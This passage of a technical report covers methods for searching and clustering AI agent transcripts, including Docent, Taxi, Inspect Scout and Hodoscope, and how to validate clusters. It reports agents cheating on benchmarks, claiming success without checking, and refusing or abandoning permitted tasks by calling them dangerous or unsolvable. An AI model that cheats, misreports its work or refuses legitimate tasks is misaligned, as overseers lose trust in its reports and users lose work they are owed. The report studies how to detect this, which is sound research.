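| Coding agent with a filter that keeps 15% of runs | Nothing | 150 million tokens | Misses whatever the filter removes |

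A model can also read only part of each run. Transluce's *Reading Steps* describes how a query can select the last five messages, or a few messages on either side of the first error. If the last five messages total 2,000 tokens per run on average, reading them in all 10,000 runs takes 20 million tokens and costs $5. These messages are enough to find out which agents claimed success, but often not enough to find out whether those agents had checked their work.

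### Filtering before reading

Most affordable searches use a cheap filter to choose which runs an expensive model reads. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 runs contain an unchecked claim. A pattern for success claims keeps 1,500 runs, including 300 of the 400, and the model recognizes 90% of the cases it reads. The search then finds 270 cases for $37.50 instead of $250. Its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is the product of the two stages:

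recall = 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675

A better model could raise this to 0.75 at most, because it never reads the 100 cases that the filter removed.

The missing cases can also distort comparisons, because agents differ in how they write. Dubois and colleagues found that the wording of models' refusals varied, especially across model generations. If one agent usually writes "all tests pass" and another writes "everything is green", a filter for the first phrase will make the second agent look more honest. Filtering by outcome has a similar effect, because a search of only failed runs would leave out every run in which the agent skipped its tests and happened to be right.

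A broad filter reduces this problem. For the test question, it could keep every run whose closing message doesn't report a failure. Trying the filter on known cases also helps. Taxi, Dar's system, does this for the automatic checks that teams write after fixing a bug. A check can list old runs that contain the bug, and Taxi reports an error if the check fails to flag them.

When nobody has documented a behavior yet, the best way to test a search for it is to read some of the runs the search rejected. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for any search that returns only matches. The same sample can later help correct a count for missed cases.

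### From Docent's search box to analysis plans

Transluce's Docent began with rubric searches. In the workflow described in *Search and Clustering*, the user filters the runs and writes a rubric. A model labels each remaining run "match" or "no match" and explains its decision with citations, and Docent clusters the results. In one example, the user searches failed runs for problems in the agent's environment, and Docent clusters the problems to show which are most common. In August 2025, *Welcome to Docent* still presented summaries, clustering and search as the tool's main functions.

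According to its documentation, Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as a primary workflow. It now recommends analysis plans, which it introduced in June 2026. These plans can still search and cluster, and this is the first use the documentation lists for them. The main difference is that a coding agent now writes the whole analysis as a short program, which a person can inspect before it runs.

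Transluce built the plans because coding agents make mistakes that don't show in their final answers. An agent may misread the data, make an unjustified assumption or pick examples that support a misleading account. To catch these mistakes, a person would have to read through hundreds of lines of the agent's log. A plan instead displays each step with its results. The steps are either queries, which select and arrange data, or readings, in which a language model analyzes what a query returned.

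Transluce's *Analysis Plans* includes a complete program for finding common mistakes:

1. **Select.** A query picks 100 transcripts.
2. **Read.** GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads each transcript separately and summarizes any mistakes in one or two sentences.
3. **Collect.** A second query gathers the 100 summaries into a single row of a table.
4. **Cluster.** GPT-5.5, a larger model, reads that row and groups the summaries into five to ten categories.

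The plan makes one model call for each row its queries return, so step 2 takes 100 calls and step 4 takes one. Docent stores the results of every step, so an analyst who rewrites the clustering prompt doesn't have to generate the summaries again.

The documentation suggests clustering again within the three most common failure modes to find failures that are both common and specific enough to fix. For example, "environment problems" might split into "test program not installed" and "network access blocked". This works well for setting priorities, but it leaves rare failures in broad categories.

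A large collection may also have too many summaries for a single clustering call. At 40 tokens each, 10,000 summaries come to 400,000 tokens, which is more than many models can process carefully at once. The analyst would need to split them into batches, as in the methods of the previous section. Counting the runs in each category takes one more reading, in which a model assigns each run to one of the category names.

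Citations become less direct with each step. A reading can cite only the material it received, as Transluce notes, so the clustering step can cite summaries but not transcripts. If a summary is wrong, the category built on it will still have a valid citation. A person has to follow the links back to the transcript to find the error.

### Looking for cheating in SWE-rebench

Transluce demonstrated analysis plans on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that measures how many recent code changes from GitHub an agent can reproduce. The team asked Claude Code to score runs for possible cheating. Claude Code wrote a plan with a query and a reading. The query selected 200 runs marked as solved. In the reading, GPT-5.5 rated how suspicious each run was from 1 to 10, with an explanation and citations. The team found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

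The query shows why inspecting a plan is useful. A reviewer can see from two lines of code that it sorts the solved runs by identifier and takes the first 200. That gives a fair sample if the identifiers are random, but not if they follow the order of tasks or models. The query also excludes failed runs, which makes sense for measuring how much cheating inflates the score, but not for measuring how often agents try to cheat.

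The reading model received the run and a general rubric, but not the intended solution, which CAISI found helpful. A suspicion score doesn't establish whether an agent cheated. For its published cases, CAISI had people review every successful instance, and it warned that its tool might have missed others.

Transluce's *Best Practices* warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one, and advises asking for data instead. For example, to find out whether a new agent overclaims more than an old one, an analyst would have a model judge each run separately and then use a query to compare the totals. By default, Docent hides a run's metadata from the model reading it, which can keep the agent's name and score from influencing the judgment.

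Even a plan that anyone can check leaves the analyst a lot of freedom. For example, an analyst could try ten rubrics and report only the one with the most striking result. *Transect* warns that this freedom threatens the reproducibility of transcript analysis. It addresses this by keeping the task context and the list of behaviors in a configuration file that evaluators reuse for related evaluations.

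### What a database query found in Taxi

Some useful questions can be answered without a model reading the runs. In Dar's security collection, four agents reviewed the same 2,737 warnings from a code-scanning tool and decided whether each pointed to a real vulnerability or was a false alarm. Dar grouped the runs by warning in SQL and found 574 warnings that all four agents had judged wrongly.

If the agents made their mistakes independently, the expected number would be the number of warnings multiplied by the four error rates:

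expected = 2,737 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Dar puts this at about 120, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 46% per agent. The actual number is almost five times as high. This alone doesn't mean the benchmark's answers are wrong, because some warnings are harder than others and agents tend to fail together on hard ones.

A text search over the file paths then showed where the shared errors were. One PHP repository accounted for 265 of the 574.

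| | Warnings | Wrong for all four agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PHP repository | 803 | 265 | 33% |
| All other code | 1,934 | 309 | 16% |

The benchmark labels 5% of this repository's warnings as real vulnerabilities, but the agents called 58% of them vulnerable. The code they cited does look exploitable. Some of it inserts text from a web request directly into a database command. Dar suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that the benchmark counts a flaw as a false alarm if it existed before the code change under review. In either case, some of the agents' answers that were counted as errors may be correct.

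The repository explains only part of the pattern. When its warnings are excluded, all four agents were still wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected. These could include more bad labels, but they could also be mistakes that the agents share.

The query worked because it combined each run's outcome with the files the agent had opened. A rubric search that processed one run at a time could not have found that four agents agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key.

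### The seven-step guidance

The UK's AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching transcripts. Its basic unit is a scanner, a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result such as a label or a count. A scanner can use either a text pattern or a language model with a rubric.

The guidance that Dubois and colleagues published in April 2026 uses Inspect Scout for its examples. Its authors come from AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND, Meridian Labs and two universities. They divide an analysis into seven steps:

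1. Define its purpose.
2. Put the transcripts into a database.
3. Explore them, partly by hand.
4. Turn the general question into specific signals.
5. Develop a scanner for those signals.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results.

They recommend starting an exploratory search with a broad query such as "identify any errors" and narrowing it later, for instance to Python syntax errors. They also suggest giving the model an "other" category and asking it to explain each use. In a search for unchecked claims, this category might include a run in which the agent wrote a test that could never fail. They advise reading some transcripts of successful runs with suspiciously few steps by hand, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

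Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on hacking challenges. They read low-scoring runs and found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The keyword search described at the start of this report missed many such refusals, so they wrote a scanner with four labels: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. When they first tried it on a few transcripts, the scanning model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, which they fixed with a clearer prompt.

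On 400 validation samples, the scanner achieved an F1 of 0.998 at detecting whether a run contained a refusal, and it chose the right label out of four 99.0% of the time. While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had abandoned a task after claiming it was unsolvable or the environment was broken, so they added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal. The near-perfect F1 had measured only how closely the scanner matched the labeling researcher's use of the old definition.

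The new definition may be too broad. Some benchmark tasks, such as the broken InterCode exercises, are impossible, and an agent that correctly reports this has not refused the task. Distinguishing such reports from refusals would require checking the task itself.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the current advice comes from informal experience. They list basic questions that still need systematic study, including how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer and how much their answers vary between scans of the same transcript.

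### Should clustering come first or last?

Dar and Transluce recommend clustering at different stages. Dar's Taxi clusters every step first, so that people and coding agents have an overview to help them write queries. The plans in Transluce's Docent usually start by having a model read each run, then cluster the model's answers.

Clustering comes first mainly because people can't search for a problem they haven't thought of. In Taxi's live cases, for example, nobody had reason to suspect that the search tool was broken and that "no matches found" was false. Clusters also provide new categories to count in queries. When Dar grouped the security runs by the subject of the code, he found that all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on warnings about website front ends and network security, but almost 90% of the time on code they had identified as third-party or not used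 in production.

Dar argues that tools such as Docent also become too expensive at production scale, because a language model has to read every run. Reading only a sample is cheaper but can easily miss a rare fault.

Clustering last is useful because the groups then relate to the analyst's question. Clustering the raw steps may group them by something else. In Dar's results, embedding clusters divided the security runs by what the code was about, such as web forms or database commands, and he needed text patterns to divide them by what the agents did. Having a model read first avoids much of this, because the model writes down only the mistake or the claim. Transluce also advises clustering summaries instead of full transcripts, but to cope with long inputs.

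The two orders are similar if the first reading uses a question as broad as "what mistakes did the agent make?", which works like the facet prompts that Clio uses before clustering. They still differ in whether a language model reads the runs before they are grouped, and the better choice depends mostly on the size of the collection. For a few thousand benchmark runs, having the model read everything costs little compared with running the agents, and it produces more relevant groups. For millions of steps from live service, clustering first may be the only affordable way to cover them all.

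The best starting point also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether agents claim success without checking can start with a search, then cluster the matches to see which checks the agents skipped. An overview would add little here. It is more useful for a collection that nobody has examined, and Dar suggests using clusters and queries to narrow down what a language model then reads. The clusters then act as another low-compute filter, so the model will miss any case in a cluster that nobody chose to open.

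## How to tell whether a cluster is real

Analysts use clusters to decide which runs to read and which faults to fix, so they need to know which clusters to trust. Asking whether a cluster is "real" can mean asking any of four questions.

| Question | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Are the members alike? | Silhouette score |
| Does the grouping survive a rerun? | Cluster again with another seed, sample or prompt, and compare |
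| Does the label describe the members? | Have someone apply the label to runs without knowing which cluster they came from |
| Is the grouping useful for a stated purpose? | Use it for that purpose and measure the result |

A cluster can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Suppose forty runs all worked on the same calendar library but failed for a dozen different reasons. Their embeddings would be similar, they would probably be grouped together every time the clustering was run, and "calendar library tasks" would describe them accurately. The cluster would help someone deciding which library needs better documentation, but not someone trying to learn why the runs failed.

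### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

It would be convenient if mathematics could settle which clustering is correct. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that receive only the distances between items and choose the number of clusters themselves. He proved that no such method can have all of these properties:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
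- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

No clustering method can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, some distances make the method put everything in one cluster, and others make it return two. If we shrink all the distances in the two-cluster case by the same factor, until the largest is smaller than the smallest distance in the one-cluster case, the method must still return two clusters by scale invariance. But moving the members of the single cluster closer together would give the same distances, so by consistency the method must return one cluster, which is a contradiction.

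A method that chooses the number of clusters therefore lacks at least one property. BIRCH isn't scale-invariant, because its limit on a cluster's radius is a fixed distance. HDBSCAN lacks richness, because it can't return a cluster below the minimum size. The theorem doesn't imply that clusters are meaningless or that all groupings are equally good.

The argument also fails once the analyst fixes the number of clusters, since the method never has to choose between one and two. Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David (2012), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, limited richness to groupings into k clusters and showed that the three conditions are then compatible. Single linkage, which keeps merging the two clusters with the closest pair of members until k are left, satisfies all three. So does a method that minimizes the total distance between members of the same cluster. The two methods can return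 different clusters for the same data, so the conditions don't identify a correct answer even when k is fixed. The analyst also still has to choose k, and single linkage is prone to the chaining described earlier.

Consistency is the most disputed condition, as Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. For example, a cluster of runs with testing problems might tighten into two dense groups, one with missing test programs and one with time-outs. Because all the distances within the cluster have shrunk, a consistent method must still return one cluster, even though two would now make more sense.

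A tree can contain both the large cluster and its two parts. Kuroda and colleagues prove that infinitely many methods satisfy all three conditions once the conditions are adapted to trees. These methods can produce very different trees, but for any finite set of them, clusters that are separated widely enough from everything else appear in every tree. For agent runs, this suggests that many methods should find the groups of identical error messages, while the boundaries between kinds of bad decisions will depend on the method.

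### The same steps, grouped for two purposes

*Clustering: Science or Art?* (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012) argues that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing what the user will use it for. The two taxonomies that Dar built with Taxi, for example, both cover the same 87,140 steps, in which four agents reviewed security warnings.

| | Text patterns | Text patterns and embeddings |
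|---|---|---|
| First division | Tool used | Tool used |
| Further divisions | Patterns for the agent's activity, its target and its reasons | K-means on embeddings |
| Groups at the lowest level | 29 | 36 |
| What the groups reflect | Behavior | Subject of the code |
| Examples | Looking for protections, recovering from an error | Database queries, container configuration |

If an agent searched a database query for a safeguard, the first taxonomy would group that step with searches for safeguards in web forms, and the second would group it with other steps about database queries. Both placements are correct. Someone designed the first taxonomy's text patterns to follow behavior, whereas k-means grouped steps by subject without anyone specifying that it should.

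Dar found a use for each taxonomy. The behavior groups help predict what an agent will do next. In runs he had set aside, knowing the current behavior reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, which is like narrowing 18 equally likely options to 10. The subject groups show where agents make mistakes, such as on warnings about website front ends. The large gaps in accuracy between subjects didn't come from a few unusual code changes, since each subject covered at least 134 changes and leaving out its three largest changes moved its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

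### Are the members alike?

The silhouette score, defined earlier, is quick to compute and useful for comparing settings. But a fairly high score doesn't mean there are gaps between the clusters. *Clustering – What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners are Doing Wrong* (2018) gives the example of points spaced closely along a long line. If close neighbors have to share a cluster, all the points end up in one cluster, including the two ends, which are far apart.

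K-means will divide a line of evenly spaced points even though it contains no groups. With k = 2, it splits the numbers from 1 to 10 into 1–5 and 6–10, and the average silhouette is 0.56, although the gap between 5 and 6 is no wider than any other. The clearly separate groups {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12} score 0.85. To interpret a score, an analyst can compare it with the score from clustering artificial data that has the same overall spread but no groups.

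The score also depends on what the embedding captures. In this invented example, the first number mostly reflects the subject of the task and the second reflects the cause of failure.

| Run | Subject | Cause of failure | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dates | Missing test program | (0, 0) |
| B | Dates | Misread instructions | (0, 2) |
| C | Payments | Missing test program | (10, 0) |
| D | Payments | Misread instructions | (10, 2) |

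Grouping these runs by subject gives an average silhouette of 0.80, while grouping them by cause gives −0.39. An analyst who wanted to group the runs by cause but chose the grouping with the higher silhouette would end up grouping them by subject.

### Does the grouping survive a rerun?

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 may become cluster 4 when the analyst reruns the algorithm with another random seed. The **Rand index** compares two clusterings without using these numbers. It is the share of item pairs that are in the same cluster in both clusterings or in different clusters in both.

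Suppose the first clustering of six runs is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and the second is {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5, 6}. Both clusterings put 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, and both separate five pairs (1 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 4), so they agree on 7 of the 15 possible pairs, or 47%.

That may sound like moderate agreement, but two random clusterings would also agree on many pairs. The **adjusted Rand index** corrects for this:

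ARI = (shared − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Here "shared" is the number of pairs together in both clusterings, which is 2. Each clustering has 6 of the 15 pairs together, so the expected number if the runs were shuffled at random is 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4. The maximum is the average of the two totals, which is 6. The result is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) = −0.11. A value of 1 means the clusterings are identical and 0 means they agree as much as expected by chance, so these two agree slightly less than that.

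The adjusted index depends mostly on large clusters, because they contain most of the pairs. Suppose 1,000 runs form two clusters of 495 and one of 10, and a rerun merges the small cluster into a large one. The index is still 0.98, even though the only rare behavior no longer has its own cluster. The index also requires every run to be in exactly one cluster, so it doesn't suit overlapping categories. A low value doesn't show that either clustering is wrong. Taxi's two taxonomies, for example, would probably have a low index because they divide the steps by different criteria.

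When a language model proposes the categories, the analyst first has to match up differently worded names. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, did this for customer feedback. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 three questions about the same 1,000 comments, ten times each. One question was about the top five reasons customers gave feedback. They matched themes whose names had similar embeddings and computed

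churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

where M is the number of matched themes and K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the two lists. Two lists of five with one theme in common have a churn of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

| Method | Average churn |
|---|---|
| Read all the comments in one call | 0.765 |
| Analyze ten batches, then merge | 0.841 |
| Query a saved taxonomy | 0.104 |

Even with the most stable of three prompts, the first method's themes changed so much when it was repeated that two lists of five themes from identical data would share only about one. Working in batches, as most methods for proposing categories do, didn't make the lists more stable. Part of the instability comes from asking for a short list, since a theme that slips from fifth place to sixth counts as lost.

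Complete lists may be more stable. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) used five random seeds to generate five versions of a taxonomy of how two models reason about code. The versions contained 93 features in total, and most clusters of similar features included some from at least four versions. Clustering similar features is looser than matching names one-to-one, as Bagal and colleagues did, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

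The saved taxonomy gave stable answers largely because the themes had been created, and the comments assigned to them, before the model received the question. The answers would have been just as stable if the themes had been wrong, and Bagal and colleagues stress that they measured stability, not correctness.

A rerun also tests only the stages that the analyst repeats, so clustering the same summaries again can't reveal mistakes in them. A model that scores the result can also give the same result different scores. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) had three models score each taxonomy five times on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores for the same taxonomy averaged 0.26 to 0.50 points, depending on the model. A difference of a few tenths between two taxonomies could therefore come from the scoring alone.

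### Does the label describe the members?

One way to check whether a cluster has a recognizable theme is to show a reader five of its runs mixed with one from another cluster, without the label, and ask them to pick out the intruder. A random guess would be right one time in six. The intruder should come from the nearest cluster, because the test is too easy if, say, a flight booking is placed among coding tasks.

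Blind assignment tests whether a cluster's label distinguishes its members from other runs. Suppose a reader receives the label "missing test software" and a shuffled set of 20 runs from that cluster and 20 from a neighboring one, without being told which are which. The reader decides that the label fits 18 of the members and 12 of the neighbors. Checking only the members would suggest that the label is 90% accurate, but only 18 of the 30 runs it seems to fit (60%) belong to the cluster.

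*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) tested topic models and document clusters in a similar way. Each reader looked at seven documents and some keywords from a topic and wrote a label for it. The reader then scored how well seven other documents and an unrelated control document fit the label. The researchers measured agreement between readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

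| Material | Agreement on which documents fit |
|---|---|
| Groups based on Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 |
| Topics found in Wikipedia articles, three methods | 0.55–0.71 |
| Topics found in summaries of US bills, three methods | 0.31–0.37 |

The high score for Wikipedia's own categories shows that readers could do the task when the groups were clear. They agreed much less about the bills. Agent transcripts are probably at least as hard as the bills for people who don't know the software.

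Hoyle and colleagues also found that the best language models did the job about as well as a human reader, so testing thousands of clusters is affordable. But where human readers often disagree with each other, matching one of them is an easy standard to meet.

Checks that aren't blind tend to give more favorable results. Tamkin and colleagues compared the titles of 183 Clio clusters with their contents and judged 99% of the titles accurate for ordinary conversations and 96% for conversations flagged as potentially harmful. The most common problem in the flagged clusters was a title that described the harm too generally. Comparing a title with its cluster's own members is a poor way to catch this problem, because an overly broad title still fits them.

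An accurate label can also show that a cluster isn't what the analyst was looking for. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for bioinformatics agents, used clustering to search for failure modes and had a model name each cluster after reading the eight descriptions nearest the center and three from the edge. Some names were specific enough to act on, such as one for agents that had added well-known genes from memory to a list they had computed. But three clusters contained no agent failures, so the researchers set them aside.

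### Recovering known topics

If researchers create the data themselves, they can compare the clusters with known answers. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio this way. They wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subtopics and then 19,476 conversations. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without knowing the topics. Then the researchers gave it the list of topics and had it assign each cluster to one of them. Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested.

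In a second test, with 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the conversations and the summaries, and partly to overlap between topics such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

These results show that Clio's summaries and clusters preserve the topic of a conversation. A method that failed this test would be hard to trust on harder tasks. But the test gives little evidence about whether Clio can discover unknown failures, for three reasons.

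- **Clio had the list of topics.** It didn't have to invent the right categories. The researchers also ran it without the list, but judged that result only by inspection. Most of the categories were sensible, though many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".
- **The topics were common.** They averaged about 970 conversations each, whereas a fault in 1% of a collection that size would occur in about 195.
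- **Topics are what embeddings capture best.** A failure such as skipping tests can occur in any kind of task, so runs that share it may have little else in common.

Comparing discovered categories with failures that people have already found is closer to the real task than Clio's test. Lu and colleagues did this with about 500 agent runs from each of three benchmarks, using experts' written explanations of why each run failed. The discovered categories matched the expert's reason in 58–88% of the runs, depending on the benchmark, as judged by GPT-5. This test can't measure how well the method finds failures that the experts missed.

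### Looking for known cheating in agent runs

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) comes closest to testing discovery with planted behavior. It used three datasets. The first was ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. The second was a set of SWE-bench runs in which an agent could look up the correct repair in the project's version history. The third was the coding benchmark Commit0, where the researchers discovered the same kind of leak themselves.

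The tool Hodoscope compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on one benchmark. A language model summarizes each tool call without project details, and Hodoscope embeds the summaries and plots them on a t-SNE map. It then directs a reviewer to areas where one group has many more calls than the others. Its developers counted how many calls a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

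| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN clusters, compared across groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, a reviewer guided by the HDBSCAN clusters would have needed three times as many calls as one who read at random. Clustering can therefore make a behavior harder to find, even when it helps on other data. Without the summaries, Hodoscope also did no better than random reading on SWE-bench. These results are averages over ten trials, each with a new t-SNE map and a different half of the data, which is reassuring given the known problems with such maps.

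The discovery in Commit0 held up when its maintainers removed the version history. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each. The scores are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks and the four models each lost two. Some of those smaller drops could be chance.

Hodoscope depends on a difference between groups, so it would probably miss a fault that all of them share. The experiment measures only how soon a reviewer finds one example, not whether a cluster contains all the cases or has an accurate label. In ImpossibleBench, the researchers gave the agents a reason to cheat but didn't control how often they cheated.

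A stricter test would plant a fault in a known number of runs. For example, researchers could make a search tool return false "no matches found" messages in 20 out of 2,000 runs, spread over many kinds of task. They could then check whether those runs form a cluster, whether the cluster reappears with other seeds, and whether someone who reads only its label can pick out the affected runs. No published study of agent runs seems to have done this.

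## When clusters reflect surface features and not causes

A cluster can have similar members, survive reruns and fit its label, and still be no help in explaining why its runs failed. It may have formed around a **surface feature**, a property of a run's text, such as its topic, wording or length, that can group runs without explaining their outcome. The argument for expecting such clusters has three premises and a conclusion:

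1. The embedding or summary of a run reflects its task, topic, style and length as well as the agent's behavior.
2. Runs often differ more in these features than in behavior.
3. Clustering separates runs where they differ most.
4. A cluster with many failures may therefore only mark hard tasks.

### Task, style and length leave traces

Scaffolds and models both leave traces in transcripts. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared coding agents built on several scaffolds, including SWE-agent, whose instructions are about 350 characters long, and OpenHands, whose instructions are 5,602 characters long. Full transcripts from the two therefore differ before the agents act. SWE-agent's runs also usually have two to three times as many steps as OpenHands', according to *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025).

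Word choice also varies by model. In Dar's security reviews, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 examined the same warnings with the same tools, but Gemini often wrote about its own process ("first step", "final decision"), while DeepSeek tended to use terms such as "unsanitized" and "user-controlled data".

Analysts can embed a facet summary that leaves out the task and the style instead of the full transcript, and many of the methods described earlier rely on this. But the task also influences what the agent does, and a summary of behavior preserves that influence. Dar counted how many steps of each run fell into each behavior category and computed the cosine similarity between these counts.

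| Runs compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two models on the same warning | 0.58 |
| One model on two different warnings | 0.29 |
| Unrelated runs | 0.23 |

The similarity is computed from counts of behaviors rather than text embeddings, so shared vocabulary can't fully explain it. Some of the categories depend on the kind of file the agent was looking at, which probably explains part of the effect. Even so, the warning affected the investigation far more than the model did.

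Similar behavior also didn't guarantee the same answer. When two models reached opposite verdicts on a warning, their behavioral similarity was only 0.022 lower than when they agreed. On one warning about container settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 read the same three files in the same order and ran the same search, but one reported a vulnerability and the other a false alarm. Clustering these runs by their actions would group a right answer with a wrong one, because the models differed in how they judged what they had read.

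### The largest difference wins

The example below has four invented runs, each with an embedding of two numbers. The first number reflects the task, and the second reflects whether the agent skipped its tests.

| Run | Task | Tests | Embedding | After subtracting the task's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Date repair | Ran | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| B | Date repair | Skipped | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
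| C | Payment form | Ran | (3, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| D | Payment form | Skipped | (3, 1) | (0, 0.5) |

K-means with two clusters looks for the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances J. If it groups the runs by task, the centers are (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), and every run is 0.5 from its center:

J = 4 × 0.5² = 1

If it groups them by behavior, the centers are (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), and every run is 1.5 from its center:

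J = 4 × 1.5² = 9

K-means therefore groups the runs by task. In this arrangement, J is the square of the gap not used for grouping, so k-means groups by the larger gap. If skipping the tests had changed the second number by 4 instead of 1, J would have been 16 when grouping by task, and k-means would have grouped the runs by behavior instead.

Subtracting each task's mean embedding, (0, 0.5) for one task and (3, 0.5) for the other, reverses which grouping has the lower J. Runs A and C now coincide, as do B and D, so grouping by behavior gives J = 0, while grouping by task still gives J = 1.

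Real text embeddings can behave the same way. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French. The embeddings varied most along a direction that separated the two languages almost exactly, even though the summaries covered the same cases. When the researchers pooled senators' tweets with summaries of congressional bills, k-means produced clusters dominated by one source or the other.

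Using more clusters would help only partly. With k = 3, k-means keeps the tasks apart and splits one of them by behavior, and with k = 4, every run has its own cluster. In a collection with 500 tasks, k-means might not separate runs by behavior until there were more than 500 clusters, and runs with the same behavior would then be scattered across them. HDBSCAN doesn't minimize J, but it starts from the same distances, so it would also link the two runs on each task first.

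The premise about which features vary most fails more easily. It doesn't hold if all the runs respond to one prompt, or if a fault leaves nearly identical text everywhere, like the false "no matches found" messages in Taxi's live cases. A language model that applies written categories also doesn't have to group runs by their largest difference, although it can still propose categories that describe tasks.

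### Hard tasks and long runs

A **confounder** is a factor that influences both a behavior and the outcome, and so makes them look causally linked. Task difficulty is the obvious one for agents. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one, with these invented results:

| Task | Passed runs | Their average steps | Failed runs | Their average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
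| Easy | 8 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| Hard | 2 | 60 | 8 | 50 |
| Both | 10 | 28 | 10 | 43 |

Failed runs are shorter than successful ones within each task, but longer in the combined data because most of them come from the hard task, where every run takes more steps.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found this reversal in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. The agents used models released between 2023 and 2025. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But within the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%).

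The difference matters when deciding which runs to stop. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* found that failed runs were longer and suggested that stopping some runs early could save computation. A simple length limit would achieve some of that saving by abandoning hard tasks, including attempts that were about to succeed.

The reversal doesn't show that longer runs cause success, because comparing different agents on one task controls for difficulty but not for differences between the agents. A stronger model might solve more tasks and also work longer on each. Each agent tried each task only once, so Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't compare an agent's successes with its own failures on the same task.

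Their other findings have the same problem. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. Those that spent more of their steps on validation also did better (0.50), though one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation. The researchers recommend treating early edits as a warning sign. But the agent that edited immediately used Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, while one that waited about nine steps used Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Much of the correlation between waiting and success could reflect better models.

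Adjusting for difficulty is also hard without comparing runs on the same task. Every agent failed the same 12 tasks, although each required changing at most ten lines in one file and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. An analyst who measured difficulty by the size of the fix would have counted these tasks as easy.

Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agent's attempt at each of the 12 tasks and found that ten failed because of poor judgment about where or how broadly to change the code. In one, the resolution of a figure doubled every time a program saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files that control how figures appear on screen, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves them. The ten tasks came from three unrelated software projects, so clustering by subject would probably have separated them.

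Clusters of hard tasks can still be useful leads. For instance, all four agents in Dar's data did badly on warnings about website front ends. They judged the code vulnerable 88% of the time there, although no more than 18% of the warnings in any subject were real vulnerabilities. The subject cluster therefore revealed a specific error, but not its cause.

Runs sometimes fail because the task is flawed. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1 of its benchmark of command-line tasks. The largest gains came from tasks that had failed because software had changed since they were created, resources didn't match, or the instructions were wrong. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. A cluster made up mostly of runs on such tasks would have been worth investigating.

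### Masking names and comparing runs within a task

The simplest remedy is to replace file names, project names and similar details with placeholders before embedding or summarizing. This takes little work and prevents two runs from matching only because they mention the same file. Numbered placeholders, such as "file 1", also keep the distinction between opening one file twice and opening two different files.

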